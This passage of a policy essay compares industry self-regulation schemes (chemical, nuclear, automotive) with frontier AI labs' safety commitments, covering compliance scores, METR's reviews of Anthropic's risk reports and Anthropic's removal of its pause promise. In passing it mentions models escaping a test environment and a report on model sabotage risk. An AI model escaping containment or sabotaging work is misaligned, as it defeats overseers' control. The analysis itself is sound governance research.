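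The companies that joined tended to be large, well known and focused on chemicals, so they had a lot to lose from the industry's bad name. They were also dirtier than others in the same line of business, and their scores improved more slowly than those of non-members. This difference was statistically significant when King and Lenox compared members with non-members, but not when they compared each company with itself over time. The second comparison depends on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. King and Lenox found no sign in either comparison that the programme helped.

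The industry's toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the period. However, only non-members improved faster after 1990, while members kept improving at about their earlier pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned critics' attention towards the companies outside it.

Companies that find pollution hard to cut may be more eager to join, and they would have improved slowly anyway. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to separate the programme's effect from such differences. A company joins as a whole, although its plants face different conditions. Suppose local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining the programme now costs Dow less, so its plant in Louisiana is more likely to end up in the programme, even though nothing has changed in Louisiana. The researchers used differences in conditions at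 a company's other plants to estimate the effect of membership itself.

In a working version of the paper, they found no average reduction in pollution intensity (pollution adjusted for a plant's size), and several of their calculations showed a 7–9% increase in toxicity-weighted air pollution intensity. In the version published in 2013, which used a larger sample of 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% on average, and its pollution intensity by 15.1%. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so membership offset nearly four years of decline.

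The exact figure evidently depends on the sample and method. The method would also be unreliable if cleaner techniques spread from the New Jersey plant to the Louisiana one, though the researchers tested for this. Neither they nor King and Lenox found that joining led the average member to pollute less. These results apply to the programme before 2002, when it did not require outside certification.

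### Adverse selection and free riding

King and Lenox explain the programme's failure partly by adverse selection, which occurs when the companies most eager to join a scheme are the ones with the most to hide. A heavy polluter gains more than a clean company from a membership that makes the two look alike. After an accident, the polluter can also cite its membership as evidence that it followed accepted practice. The Business Roundtable's original signatories, who had worse legal records than their peers, may have had similar reasons for signing.

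Members may do little once they have joined because they can free ride on the others. Suppose an industry has 100 companies of equal size, and one of them could spend $10 million on cleaner equipment that would raise the value of the industry's reputation by $50 million. The company would get back only its share, $500,000, so it leaves the spending to the others, who have the same reason not to spend. A penalty of more than $9.5 million for failing to install the equipment would change the decision.

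Responsible Care relied on social pressure instead. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill (2011) reports in *Changing Business as Usual* that executives from leading chemical companies pressed laggards at industry meetings to follow the codes. The commission thought this pressure mattered more to the programme's success than the threat of expulsion did, but judging by the pollution data, it wasn't enough.

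### The nuclear operators' institute

After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, the utilities that ran America's nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The oil spill commission studied INPO as a possible model for offshore drilling.

At the time, INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. A team of about 20 people spent two weeks at the site and several more weeks preparing and reviewing. About a third were permanent staff, and the rest were on loan from the industry. Some of those on loan joined for a single inspection and could not work for the utility that owned the plant. The team examined maintenance, training and management, and watched operators work in a simulator. INPO then graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president revealed all the grades to the utilities'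 chief executives in a private room, where anyone whose plant had received a 4 had to explain why.

Poor grades also cost utilities money, because their mutual insurance company saw the grades and charged the best plants lower premiums. No utility had ever left INPO. One that did would have had to prove to the insurer that it had equivalent oversight, and would probably still have risked losing its cover.

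INPO could also turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that can shut a plant down. King and Lenox cite the political scientist Joseph Rees, who called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet." From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees were sleeping on the job. INPO was dissatisfied with the owner's response and kept pressing. The NRC eventually closed the plant. A panel convened by INPO then condemned the owner's plan for reopening it, and several top executives lost their jobs.

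The utilities also had reason to care about one another's safety. Jack Devanney, a nuclear power blogger, argues that the Price-Anderson Act made them one another's insurers, since all of them could be required to help pay for an accident at any one plant. A bad accident could also turn the public against nuclear power everywhere. Camacho (2026) writes in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that the Fukushima disaster in Japan halted an expected revival of nuclear power in the United States and spurred Germany to abandon it.

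The industry's safety record improved greatly. The commission reports far fewer emergency shutdowns and a sixfold fall in the rate of radiation accidents since the 1980s. It is hard to say how much of this INPO caused, because every utility joined, leaving no non-members for comparison, and the NRC was also inspecting the plants. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has criticised INPO's inspections as not rigorous enough and questioned whether an industry-funded body can be impartial.

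Safety was also often profitable. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, so a plant that avoids shutdowns saves money. INPO's record is therefore better evidence that self-regulation can spread good practice than that it can make companies accept a large loss. An AI lab that pauses for six months gets no comparable saving.

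Several startups that want to build new kinds of reactor are hesitating to join INPO. Only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for such reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers by April 2026, though some of the others said they might join later. Meanwhile, the NRC plans to inspect plants less often, and its chairman has justified this by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. Fewer inspections may weaken the government oversight that helped make self-regulation work.

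### The carmakers' agreement

In 1998 the European Automobile Manufacturers' Association (ACEA) promised to cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of new cars sold in the European Union to 140 grams per kilometre by 2008. Japanese and Korean manufacturers made similar commitments. Voluntary commitments by the industry were one of three parts of the EU's strategy on car emissions (Council of the European Union, 2008).

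Unlike the chemical codes, this promise had a numerical target and a deadline, so anyone could check whether the industry was on course. But the target was an average for the whole industry, so a company that made its cars cleaner paid the full cost and shared the credit with its competitors. Makers of large cars were also much further from the target than makers of small ones. The World Resources Institute's *Transparency Issues with ACEA Agreement* criticized the lack of public information about how the costs would fall on different companies.

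Everyone expected from the start that the European Commission would regulate if the industry missed its target, but the Commission was slow to act. In a European Parliament debate (2007), Chris Davies, who was leading the Parliament's work on the subject, said that average emissions were still a little under 160 grams. He asked why there was no legislation some five years after it became clear that the carmakers were falling behind. ACEA had opposed a binding law the previous November, according to IEMA's *Carmakers reject EU plan for CO2 emissions law* (2006). The industry missed the target, and the EU made limits mandatory in 2009.

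### Promising in order to prevent a law

Companies may regulate themselves to avoid government regulation. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998) models how this works. Companies first choose how much to cut their pollution voluntarily. The public then decides whether to spend the time and money to campaign for a law. If people campaign, the companies lobby against them, and both sides' efforts determine how strict the law will be.

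Suppose a law would be worth $100 million to the public and campaigning for it would cost $30 million. The public would gain $70 million by campaigning, so the companies can prevent the campaign by making voluntary cuts worth at least that much to the public. If campaigning costs $90 million, cuts worth $10 million are enough. If it costs more than $100 million, the companies don't need to do anything. (In the full model, voluntary cuts also change what a campaign would achieve.) When campaigning is very cheap, preventing it may require such large cuts that the companies fight over the law instead.

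Maxwell and colleagues tested the model on releases of 17 toxic chemicals, which fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992 even though, they say, no regulation required it. States where more people belonged to two large conservation groups had lower releases per dollar of industrial output, after controlling for income, population and other factors. This fits the model, but companies may have feared boycotts or bad publicity as well as new laws.

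The labs have behaved in some of the ways the model describes. OpenAI cited the White House commitments when it opposed California's SB 1047, much as Union Carbide had reportedly cited Responsible Care as a reason to refuse stricter environmental practices. After OpenAI's Chris Lehane concluded that states would regulate anyway, the company tried to shape the legislation, which is roughly what the model predicts companies will do when they can't prevent a law.

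In the model, companies restrain themselves less if the threat of law fades. The model assumes that they can't undo the cuts they have already made, for example because they have installed cleaner equipment. A lab can rewrite its safety framework, so a weaker threat should lead labs to loosen existing promises as well as make fewer new ones. The same assumption underlies the model's most favourable result, that under some conditions the public is better off with voluntary cuts than if it had fought for a law. That result may not hold if people give up their campaign in return for a promise that the company later withdraws.

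The threat of punishment doesn't always make promises more reliable, though. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Facilities were more likely to follow through on commitments to regulate themselves if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and also if they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions.

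This is compatible with the pre-emption model, which mainly explains why companies restrain themselves at all. The threat of regulation may lead more companies to make promises, including some that only want the threat to go away. Those companies will then do as little as they can unless someone is watching. This implies that an AI lab's promise deserves less trust if it was made under political pressure than if it was made freely, and that close inspection afterwards could restore some of that trust.

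### Which conditions the labs meet

These cases suggest that self-regulation is more likely to hold when someone independent checks each member, a member that fails faces consequences, one member's failure hurts the others, and the government is ready to intervene.

| | Responsible Care before 2002 | INPO | Carmakers' agreement | Frontier AI labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Self-assessment | Regular inspections of every plant | Industry average known | Mostly self-assessment |
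| Penalty for a member that fails | Expulsion, but never used in the first decade | Higher premiums, possible loss of insurance or closure | None for missing the average | Small fines under state laws |
| Harm to the other members | Damaged reputation | Shared liability and public hostility to nuclear power | A missed target and possible regulation | Possible regulation, but also a chance to win customers |
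| Law behind the scheme | Nothing to enforce the codes | A regulator that can close plants | A threat that took a decade to carry out | State laws that enforce each lab's own framework |

The labs' position is closer to the chemical companies' than to the nuclear utilities'. SB 53 and similar laws have added some enforcement, and Illinois has added audits, but these laws hold each lab to rules it wrote itself, much as Responsible Care let chemical companies set their own targets. The state laws also have no equivalent of INPO's link to insurance, which made INPO membership nearly compulsory.

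Their small number gives the labs one advantage over the chemical industry. Free riding is less of a problem in a small group, because each member bears more of the damage if the group fails. A handful of leading labs could also inspect one another more easily than 1,500 chemical companies could.

A bigger obstacle is that the labs only partly share a fate. A disaster at one could bring strict laws for all of them, so each has a reason to want the others to be careful. But the labs compete for the same customers, and a smaller failure at one could help the rest. The utilities had much less to gain from a neighbour's troubles because, as King and Lenox point out, regulation limited competition between them. A utility could lend its engineers to a struggling plant without losing business to it, while a lab that did the same might help a rival overtake it.

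The oil spill commission identified similar difficulties in copying INPO for offshore drilling. Oil companies use more varied and faster-changing technology than nuclear plants do, and may not want competitors' staff to see it. They also worried that cooperating on safety could expose them to antitrust claims. The first two problems are at least as serious for labs, which guard details of their models. Inspectors who work for no lab would reduce the risk to trade secrets, but they would need to be as expert as the labs' own staff. INPO attracted such experts by paying salaries comparable to the industry's.

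### Would inconsistent positions have predicted the failures?

The chemical companies' trade association promised the public that its members would improve while continuing its long effort to shield them from outside intervention. The carmakers promised lower emissions and then opposed a law to require them. The commission also cites electric utilities, which opposed regulation of toxic coal ash and later adopted a voluntary plan instead. The Environmental Protection Agency stepped back from regulating the ash, and in 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of it. Critics who distrusted these schemes because of the industries' lobbying would have been right.

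But the same critic could have distrusted the nuclear utilities, which told the public that their reactors were safe while relying on a law that limited their liability for accidents. Without a systematic comparison, it is hard to say whether the utilities' positions were less inconsistent overall than those of the other industries, so we can't estimate a likelihood ratio from these cases.

The carmakers' inconsistency wasn't an early warning either. By Davies's account, the shortfall had been visible since about 2002, four years before the association's statement against a binding law. Following the emissions figures would have revealed more, and sooner, than comparing the industry's statements.

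Differences in enforcement fit the outcomes better. The scheme backed by inspections, insurance and a regulator did well, and the schemes without them did badly. But there are only a handful of cases, and the industries partly chose how much enforcement to accept. Nuclear utilities may have agreed to strict inspections because safe plants were also profitable, in which case the low cost of compliance explains some of INPO's success.

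When the commission considered who should police oil drilling, it rejected the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main trade group, because the institute lobbied for the industry and had a record of opposing stronger safety rules. That is a good reason to keep a lobby group away from inspections, but it doesn't show that a company that lobbies will break its own promises.

A company's character also matters less when enforcement is strong. The labs face only weak penalties, so whether they keep an expensive promise depends more on how much their leaders care about keeping it, and critics have good reason to look for evidence of that.

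A company's record of compliance is more direct evidence of whether it will keep its commitments than its public positions are. Short and Toffel found that facilities with poor records were significantly less likely to follow through on their commitments to regulate themselves. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, they also found that facilities that committed to police themselves went on to have fewer abnormal releases of toxic pollution. But the evidence for this was strong only among facilities with clean records, and there was none among those with a history of problems. By the same reasoning, OpenAI's voluntary report that its models had escaped a test environment is a better sign if the company has otherwise kept its safety commitments.

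## Outside scores of how far labs keep their commitments

If contradictions are a warning sign, the labs that contradict themselves most should have the worst records of keeping their safety promises. Several outside groups have scored those records, but they relied mainly on what the companies publish, which can make their conduct look better or worse than it is.

### The White House promises

Wang and colleagues used the wording of the eight White House commitments to write 30 yes-or-no indicators. The promise to protect unreleased model weights, for example, became three indicators: secure storage, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff have access. For each of the 16 signatories, they looked for evidence in what the company itself had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed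 on 363. The full team settled the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, ahead of Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), while Apple came last with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17%. (The paper also gives this average as 23%, because its figures give Palantir full marks on weight security and its text gives Palantir zero.)

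A company earned a point only if the researchers found public proof, so undisclosed work earned nothing. Yet only one of the eight promises, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. In the text, Wang and colleagues credit only Anthropic with disclosing an insider-threat programme, but it would be surprising if Google and Amazon had none. The researchers acknowledge that companies have a reasonable motive for not describing their defences to potential thieves. A zero for weight security could therefore mean that a company had poor security or that it chose not to disclose its measures.

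Other scoring rules were generous. Companies that make no images or audio automatically passed the indicators on watermarking them, which helps explain why 14 of the 16 got full marks for that promise. The researchers also credited good conduct even when the company undercut it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there. Because the scoring erred in both directions, OpenAI's true rate of compliance could be higher or lower than 83%.

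The companies did best on disclosures that also benefited them. All 16 described what their models can do, which also advertises the models, but only five published safety evaluations. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to let the US government's AI Safety Institute test their models directly.

None of the 30 indicators required a company to give up a product or a lead over its rivals, so the scores are weak evidence about whether a lab would pause. They also don't show that the promises changed the companies' behavior, because the researchers did not score the same companies before the promises were signed. The missing comparison matters because the records of companies that signed the Business Roundtable's statement looked much the same before and after.

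### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, is broader and relies more on judgement. Seven reviewers graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators, public evidence up to June 3 and the companies' answers to a survey. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged the results.

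| Company | White House study | Institute's grade, December 2025 | Institute's grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | C+ | C |
| Google (DeepMind in the index) | 77% | C | C |
| Meta | 67% | D | D+ |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | Did not sign | D | D- |
| Alibaba | Did not sign | D- | D- |
| xAI | Did not sign | D | F |
| DeepSeek | Did not sign | D | F |
| Mistral | Did not sign | Not graded | F |

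The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or removed earlier promises to pause, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. This finding bears more directly on whether labs keep promises that require sacrifice than anything in the White House study. The letter grades, however, don't measure whether labs kept their promises, because a framework can be more detailed than its competitors' and still contain weaker promises than it used to. Anthropic received the highest grade for its safety framework, a B-, even though the institute urged it to reverse its retreat on pausing and "restore credibility of commitments."

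The institute also campaigns for regulation, and low grades help its case. When it released its summer 2025 edition, its president, Max Tegmark, said that "self-regulation simply isn't working" and called for binding standards, according to the Future of Life Institute. One of the seven reviewers, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, the group that co-sponsored California's SB 53. OpenAI subpoenaed Encode's lawyer. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether any reviewer marked a company unusually harshly. The finding about pauses depends much less on the reviewers' opinions, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a company's policy.

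Like the labs' critics, the reviewers also concluded that stated commitments are "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice," because reassuring public statements at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverge from the companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. This is an informed opinion, but the index doesn't test whether companies with larger gaps of this kind went on to break more promises.

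### Who published a framework after Seoul

One easily checked promise made in Seoul was that the signatories would publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Of the nine companies in the index, all but Alibaba and DeepSeek had signed.

By June 2026, five of the seven companies had frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. Z.ai had published none, according to the Future of Life Institute, and Mistral had not yet published a full one. Five out of seven is 71%, similar to the share of companies that met their emissions targets, but seven companies are too few for the similarity to mean much.

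A lab can also publish a framework without adopting a working rule. The reviewers said xAI had no procedure connecting a breached threshold to a release decision, so its thresholds were "effectively non-binding." A tracker that counted only published frameworks would mark xAI as having kept its promise.

### Comparing Anthropic's public and private reports

METR, a nonprofit evaluator, has reviewed several of Anthropic's periodic risk reports with access to non-public material. The reports cover risks from Anthropic's models, including the risk that the models will speed up AI research so much that safety work can't keep pace.

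Anthropic argued in its February 2026 report that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed, but only because of later evidence, and judged that the report itself did not establish the conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no."

The August report is a more serious case. Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs*, 2026). The private version was less certain, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate of the speedup was just below a factor of two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR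 calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two."

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public report had therefore understated how close Anthropic might be to its own threshold.

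Anthropic's statement, like OpenAI's claim that it "has supported" SB 53, was defensible if read literally but more reassuring than the full facts. Anthropic's matters more because it concerned a danger that the report was supposed to disclose.

METR published a fuller study the same day in November, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Most of the METR staff involved concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Brinsa notes that they would not have been surprised if the factor were 1.3 or 3. They attributed most of the increase to AI, with considerable uncertainty.

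Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the study showed Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic had just told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In an amended securities filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, basing this on what it expected from future models.

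Readers of METR's study have to take much of it on trust. METR reports that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster. When a British parliamentary committee asked about the redactions, the company refused to hand over the missing material. Replying for the company in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) said the information was commercially sensitive and accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work."

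Anthropic's reason is plausible, but it has both a safety reason and a commercial reason for secrecy here, as OpenAI did when it withheld the details of GPT-4. White's letter did not offer legislators a confidential briefing, which would have revealed much less to competitors than publication. METR also isn't a complete substitute for public scrutiny. It says that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access to models and free use of them, so it has some reason to stay on good terms with the labs.

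Several facts weigh against this. Anthropic showed METR the private report and evidently let the evaluators reveal how it differed from the public one, although it could redact non-public information. Anthropic also had the right to veto an October review of another part of the August report, but left the review intact. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the terms. Zvi Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of the labs, wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August report contained a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that Anthropic "did not have to disclose". A company determined to hide its problems would be very unlikely to invite METR in.

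On this evidence, Anthropic will probably publish its reports and tolerate criticism of them, but describe borderline results in the way that suits it. An evaluator's summary of such a result therefore deserves more weight than Anthropic's.

### Do inconsistent labs score worse?

Two companies often accused of inconsistency scored highest on keeping their White House commitments, the opposite of what critics would predict. OpenAI came first despite its double standard over training data and its lobbying on the EU's AI Act and SB 1047, and Anthropic came second. Apple, which is rarely accused of contradicting itself, came last.

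The result is similar for the Seoul promise. OpenAI published a safety framework and Z.ai did not, although critics have paid far less attention to contradictions at Z.ai than at OpenAI.

OpenAI's score is a counterexample to the broad claim that a lab with inconsistent positions won't keep its promises. But the critics mainly predict that such a lab will break its promises when competition makes them hard to keep, and the White House indicators don't test whether that happens.

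The institute's grades also can't show whether inconsistent companies are less likely to keep their commitments, because the reviewers took inconsistency into account. They advised both OpenAI and Google DeepMind to bring their policy positions into line with their safety commitments. If inconsistency directly lowers a company's grade, a correlation between the two would show only that the reviewers disapproved of inconsistency.

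Even with a better measure of compliance, there would be too few labs to reliably detect a weak correlation. With 16 companies, a correlation has to reach about 0.5 before researchers would normally rule out chance. A study would need about 194 companies to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2, the average between Hartshorne and May's cheating tests. The ranking at the top is also uncertain, because OpenAI led Anthropic by one indicator out of 30 and the two scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of their decisions.

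Differences in how much labs publish distort the comparison further. A large lab has policy staff to write the documents that earn points in a study like Wang and colleagues', and those documents also give critics more statements to compare. Suppose two labs each contradict themselves once in every 1,000 public statements. If one has made 10,000 statements and the other 1,000, a diligent critic will find about ten contradictions at the first and one at the second. The first lab may well also have the higher compliance score, but neither the score nor the number of contradictions shows which lab is more reliable. In the White House study, the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, which include the biggest developers, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%.

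Closer inspection can also make a more open lab look worse. Anthropic gave METR both its public report and its private one, which is how outsiders know that the public one was more reassuring. A lab that kept its private estimates to itself would have no such discrepancy on its record.

### What a sound test would measure

A better study would follow individual promises instead of giving each company a single score. Researchers would list the promises that had a deadline and a checkable outcome, and estimate what the lab would give up by keeping each one. A separate team, without knowing which promises were kept, would search equal-sized samples of each lab's earlier statements for contradictions, excluding any pair of statements that a general rule could justify.

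Inspectors with access to internal records would then decide whether the lab had kept each promise. If they couldn't tell, the researchers would record the outcome as unknown, not as a failure. Finally, the researchers would compare promises that were similarly hard to keep, and check whether the contradictions made forecasts more accurate than the lab's record on earlier promises did alone. Without that last check, the contradictions might seem useful for predicting outcomes that were already obvious from the lab's record.

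Counting promises instead of companies would help less than it seems to, because one lab's promises tend to succeed or fail together. If *m* promises from the same lab have an average correlation of ρ with one another, researchers divide the total number of promises by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

to find how many independent promises they are worth. With ten labs, 20 promises each and a correlation of 0.2, the 200 promises are worth only about 42. Adding more promises from the same ten labs could never raise this above 50, so a convincing study would probably have to include companies in other industries.

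Independent findings on whether labs keep their commitments should become easier to get once Illinois's annual audits begin in 2028. Companies can remove promises from the frameworks that the auditors check, so researchers will also need to track those removals.

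## Promises the labs weakened or dropped

In September 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. It removed that promise in February 2026, having never paused under it. OpenAI, Google and xAI have also dropped promises, rewritten them or released models in ways that critics say broke them. If critics are right that inconsistent public positions make a lab's commitments less credible, earlier inconsistencies should have given some warning of these changes. Labs may instead drop promises when keeping them becomes burdensome and the wording allows it.

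### What Anthropic promised in 2023

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, loosely based on the US government's levels for handling dangerous germs. ASL-2 covered the models of the time. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and survive without human help. Each higher level required tighter security and stricter controls on use.

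In the first version, Anthropic (2023) promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not meet the safety requirements for the next level. It would test a model each time the effective computing power behind it grew fourfold, and at least every three months. If a test gave a warning and the required security wasn't ready, Anthropic would stop training and check for a false alarm. If the danger was real, it would not resume training until the security was in place. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

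Anthropic's 2023 text gave the company little room to loosen its rules because of what rivals did. A footnote ruled out the excuse that other companies' language models were already just as dangerous, because accepting it would encourage a "race to the bottom". The only exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Even then, Anthropic would consult governments before loosening its rules.

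In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's interest in such policies, Anthropic described the measures as ones it was "unilaterally adopting" and called the commitment to pause perhaps their most notable aspect. Anthropic used slightly softer wording when it announced the policy to the public, writing that the system "implicitly" required a temporary pause.

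### How the escape clause grew

The second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (October 2024) kept the promise to pause but added a much broader escape clause, also in a footnote. Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. It reasoned that its own models would then add little to the overall risk. If it did so, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk publicly and press the American government to regulate.

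In 2024 Anthropic accepted a rival's recklessness as an excuse, which it had not done in 2023. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, conclude that the footnote made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle. Anthropic also weakened its promise about finances, now undertaking only to "set expectations with internal stakeholders" about possible pauses.

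Two smaller changes followed in 2025. In March, Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. On May 14 it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required protection against model theft by sophisticated insiders. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it put under ASL-3.

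Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level was misuse by large numbers of people, and that theft by a few employees would add little to it. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic accepted it just before the company first had to meet the standard. Throughout these changes, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened by describing itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and its summary did not mention the footnote.

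### What version 3.0 changed

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic separated the measures it would take regardless of what its rivals did from those it thought the whole industry should take. The unconditional commitments in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) include keeping the ASL-3 protections already in place. The most demanding safeguards, such as security strong enough to keep out hackers backed by major states, became recommendations to the industry. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

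It still promises to delay a model in two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, meaning ones that could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams.

- If Anthropic has such a model and no competitor is close, it will wait until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead.
- If every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, Anthropic will wait until its own safeguards are as good.

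Neither promise applies if even one careless competitor is close behind, which is when competitive pressure is greatest. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if others didn't match them, but it now starts from weaker ones and will raise them if others do or if it has a clear lead.

To compensate, Anthropic committed to disclose more. Every three to six months it must publish a Risk Report covering its public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk. It must say when it thinks a model is dangerous in absolute terms, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous. If it relies heavily on that comparison to justify going ahead, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body it consults about the policy, must both approve the report. Anthropic must also publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals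 and grade its own progress, though it says the goals are not "hard commitments".

### Anthropic's reasons

The announcement, Anthropic (2026), explains that the company's tests were less conclusive than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But these results didn't show that the risk was high either, which made it hard to persuade other companies or governments to act. Meanwhile, the American government had come to care more about competitiveness than safety.

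The announcement adds that a single company might find the higher safety levels impossible to meet. It cites a RAND report which found that the strictest security standard, SL5, is "currently not possible". This example somewhat overstates the difficulty, because Anthropic's own recommendations for the most dangerous models call for roughly SL4, one level lower.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, put more weight on competition. He told TIME that it would not help anyone for Anthropic to stop training models, and that it made little sense for one company to bind itself alone if its competitors were racing ahead.

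The fullest defence came from Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) wrote that he had been pushing for the change for about a year. He attributed it mainly to flaws in the original design, not to any recent discovery about politics or the danger of current models. He wrote that a voluntary pause had never been a core goal of such policies, which were meant to push companies to improve their safeguards and to give regulators something to copy. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the widespread impression that it had bound itself to pause.

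Karnofsky also described how the promise had affected work inside the company. The 2024 policy required Anthropic to treat a model as over a threshold unless it could show that the model was below it. This became harder as the tests became less conclusive, and at the next thresholds, failing to do so could have meant a pause lasting years. He felt that staff were under an "enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities or that safeguards were on track. He didn't think that Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

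Two weeks before the new policy took effect, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research. It acknowledged that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway, as it had promised.

Karnofsky's account of the pressure is believable because it reflects badly on his employer's process. His argument for removing the promise deserves more caution, since keeping it could have hurt Anthropic badly. If he is right about the pressure, outsiders should give labs less credit for never having had to pause, because a lab can keep such a promise indefinitely by always finding that its models are just below the threshold for pausing.

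He expected Risk Reports to be more honest once a finding of danger no longer triggered a pause. The first evidence is not encouraging, since METR found that Anthropic's public report in August was still more reassuring than its private one. The public report might have been even less candid under the old rule, but removing the threat of a pause was not enough to make it candid.

### Had Anthropic broken its word?

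Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit that supports work on AI safety, thought the change broke a clear commitment. Many people had understood that Anthropic would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities. Habryka believed it had, and he had already spent years questioning its employees about this. By his account, employees told him more than a dozen times that the scaling policy, unlike any vague remarks about the frontier, was an explicit commitment that he should hold Anthropic to.

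Zvi Mowshowitz made the same connection, seeing the new policy as the second time Anthropic had let people rely on an understanding and then acted as if it had never promised anything. Others complained that people had made career decisions because of the pause commitment. Karnofsky replied that he had seen surprisingly few specific examples of who had promised what and who had relied on it. He also pointed out that his own writing on such policies had discussed escape clauses all along.

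Some critics quoted Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had defended the original policy by saying that its text made clear when Anthropic would pause. Hubinger replied that they had taken this out of context, because he had been rebutting a complaint that the conditions for pausing were unclear, not that Anthropic might later change them. He said his case for such policies had always depended on governments turning them into regulation, and that people should expect less from the policies now that this looked extremely unlikely.

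To Habryka this missed the point, because a company that can change its commitment whenever it likes hasn't committed to anything.

The 2023 text allowed Anthropic to revise the policy if the board approved the changes after consulting the trust, and it said the policy would evolve. But it also said readers should expect mostly "incremental" updates, such as new safety levels and modified tests, and few people would describe removing the central promise as incremental. The word "unilaterally" in the statement to the British government is also hard to reconcile with the later view that the policy was never meant to make one company slow down alone.

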